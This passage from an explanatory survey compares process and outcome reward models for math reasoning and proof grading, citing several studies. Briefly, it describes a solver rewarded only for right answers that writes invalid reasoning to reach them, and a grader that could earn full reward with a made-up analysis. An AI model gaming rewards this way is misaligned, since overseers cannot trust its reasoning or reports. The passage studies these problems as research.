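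The product is higher for A, although A has the only doubtful step, because B's 20 small doubts together lower its product more. Longer solutions do have more places to go wrong, but the product also depends on how the writer divides the solution into steps. Ten steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.74. If the writer splits each step in two and every half also scores 0.97, the product falls to 0.54, although the mathematics is the same. The minimum avoids this bias but depends only on the worst step.

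Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and by the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as correct, the solution their process reward model scored highest had the right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models on grade-school word problems. A model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose one. The final answer was wrong for 14.8% of problems with the outcome reward model and 14.1% with the process reward model. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, human raters found reasoning mistakes in 4.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process reward model. These reasoning-error rates are too uncertain to separate the two models. The 4.4% rate,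 for example, falls to 0.6% if both raters had to see a mistake and rises to 8.3% if only one did.

The results were similar partly because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also built the process reward model by training the outcome reward model further on the step labels, so the two were not independent.

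Rewarding the solving model directly for correct answers had a clearer drawback. Its final answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained to imitate human solutions, but 19.8% of its solutions with correct answers contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. For example, one solution to a problem about face masks claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer.

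In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a larger difference on harder problems. They tested reward models on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, with 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem:

| Method of choosing | Problems with the right final answer |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that it scores highly.

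However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the training data differed in other ways. The process reward model was trained on PRM800K, in which most solutions are wrong but convincing. The outcome reward model was trained on a random sample of about ten times as many solutions. People labeled the steps, while whole solutions were labeled by a program that checked their final answers and therefore counted bad reasoning as correct if it led to the right answer.

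### The controlled comparison

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models. They trained three series of reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels:

- **Step labels:** the large process reward model from the first experiment labeled each step up to the first one it judged incorrect.
- **One label per solution:** the same large model passed a solution only if it judged every step correct.
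- **Checked answers:** a program passed a solution if its final answer was right.

Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels came second, clearly ahead of those trained on labels from checking answers.

Of the comparisons in the studies discussed here, the one between the first two kinds of label comes closest to changing only whether the label judges individual steps or the whole solution. The same model produced both kinds using the same standard, so the advantage of step labels came from knowing where the first error was. The gap between the second and third kinds shows that a better whole-solution label also helps, even though it doesn't locate the error.

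One whole-solution label was a strict pass or fail calculated from step labels, and the other was a checked final answer. Neither was a human mark for a proof, and neither recorded severity or progress, as a mark from 0 to 7 does. The step labels were unusually consistent because a single model supplied them all. Human annotators who often disagree about the first error might provide less useful training data. The researchers judged success by final answers, so the experiment doesn't show which labels would be better for choosing proofs.

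### Labels estimated from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use the method described earlier, in which a model completes the solution several times from each step. The share of completions that reach the right answer measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, but not necessarily whether the step is valid.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared process reward models trained on step labels from three sources. They tested the models on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding first errors in ProcessBench solutions.

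| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer, best of eight | First error (balanced F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests ranked the three sources in opposite orders. The sources differed only slightly on final answers, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. They differed much more on finding errors, where human labels came first with less than a third as much data.

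Testing a grader by having it choose the best of eight solutions can penalize a good grader. If the only solution with the right answer contains an invalid step, a grader that rejects it scores lower than one that misses the error.

Estimated labels also change how step scores should be combined. Suppose a valid solution has estimates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 as it gets closer to the answer. The product is 0.125 and the minimum is 0.25, both low for a correct solution. The last score, 1.0, already reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on estimated labels, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from the other two sources.

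To reduce the noise, they kept only solutions for which the completions and a language model agreed on the location of the error. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. Their final process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 for finding first errors in ProcessBench, about twice the 38.9 of an outcome reward model of the same size. The two models were almost equal at choosing the best of eight solutions, at 69.3% and 68.9%.

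### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, as evidence that rewards based only on checked answers can greatly improve reasoning. But if every attempt at a problem fails, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Step rewards could help by showing which failed attempts went well for longer.

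Gan and colleagues tested this by using a reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems with final answers.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.2% |
| Checked answers only | 63.0% |
| With a reward model trained on step labels | 59.0% |
| With a reward model trained on outcome labels | 62.9% |
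| With Reasoning State Propagation | 65.4% |

Adding the reward model trained on step labels eliminated the gain from checked answers. Gan and colleagues conclude that process rewards help only if they are good enough.

Their own method, Reasoning State Propagation, learns from both step labels and outcome labels. For each step, the reward model estimates a "break" probability, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability, that it fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is:

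p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

In the extended divisibility proof, step 6 corrects the false rule in step 4. Suppose p is 0.95 after step 3, and step 4 has a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repairing anything. Then p falls to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If step 5 changes nothing and step 6 has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, p rises to 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.92. The final score therefore reflects the correction, which a product or minimum of the step scores would not.

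The formula also lets an outcome label influence the scores of earlier steps, because the final probability depends on all of them. The method scored 65.8 on ProcessBench with both kinds of label, compared with 58.3 with step labels only and 56.2 with outcome labels only.

In reinforcement learning, the new method's average gain of 2.4 points over checked answers alone came entirely from problems from the American competition AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five problem sets, average accuracy was 70.7% with the new method and 70.9% with checked answers alone. None of the tests used proofs.

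### Training on whole-proof scores

When models are trained to write proofs, the reward usually has to come from a grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on experts' scores for whole proofs. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader had to list any faults and then predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its prediction and the expert's score.

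A grader could earn this reward in full even if its analysis was wrong. If the experts gave the divisibility proof 0.5, the grader could invent a fault in step 1, overlook step 4 and still predict 0.5. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the graders' written analyses, and used these ratings to train a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, which they call "meta-verification". When they added the second grader's assessment to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

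They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn a reward of up to 0.24 by accurately describing the proof's faults, but it earned nothing for its self-assessment if it claimed the proof was perfect.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked its proofs. These results required a large search that began with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

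The results show that a model can learn to write strong proofs without labels on every step, but not that a score alone is enough, because the second grader also checked the reported faults. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on step labels, so their results can't show which kind of label works better.

### Step labels from formal checking

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proof steps without human annotators. A model wrote each step in both prose and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. The resulting dataset, LeanPRM, has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 labeled correct and 4,264 labeled incorrect.

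The "correct" labels seem much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. Before filtering the data, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 look for the first error in a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found an error in only 27 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Many of the other 20 had probably failed because of how the model had written the formal version.

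The researchers then removed proofs whose first failure they had classed as formal, about 36% of the incorrect ones, but some doubtful labels remained. Claude judged 13 of 30 steps flagged for invalid inequality bounds to be sound, the same share as for the unjustified assumptions mentioned earlier. These two classes are the largest left and make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If Claude was right, more than a fifth of the incorrect proofs in the final dataset have their first error marked at a sound step. But Claude can miss errors, and no person checked its verdicts.

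Training on LeanPRM worked well despite these doubtful labels. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates.

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: every step label right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify: verdict on the whole response | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench: first error | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
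| PRMBench: first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench: fully correct or not | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench is weaker evidence than Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, because its proofs and labels come from the same process as the training data, while people graded the solutions in the other two. But the gain in choosing proofs was small. When the model trained on LeanPRM chose among 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

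This experiment compares two sets of step labels, not step labels with whole-proof marks. The reward also combined both kinds of verdict, weighting the step labels at 70% and the whole-proof verdict at 30%. LeanPRM may have done better partly because it consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists of problems with final answers. To separate the effect of the label source from that of the problem type, the researchers would have to train on the same proofs with labels from different sources.

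### Training success and reliable labels

A model can learn useful patterns from labels that are often wrong or disputed. Suppose 1,000 training proofs contain the same false rule as the divisibility proof, and annotators mark step 4 as the first error in 700 of them and step 5 in the other 300. If two annotators independently labeled the same proof with these probabilities, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But a model that learned to predict the more common label would choose step 4 every time.

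If the proportions were reversed, the model would choose step 5 just as consistently. Training can average out random disagreement among the labels, but the model still reproduces a mistake or convention that most labels share. A test labeled the same way would count the shared mistake as correct.

Poor results don't prove that labels are unreliable either. The model trained on human step labels came last when Zhang and colleagues scored its choice of solutions by their final answers, but first when they tested how well it found the error. To measure the labels' reliability, researchers need a second competent grader to label a sample independently, as Fang and colleagues did with 180 solutions.
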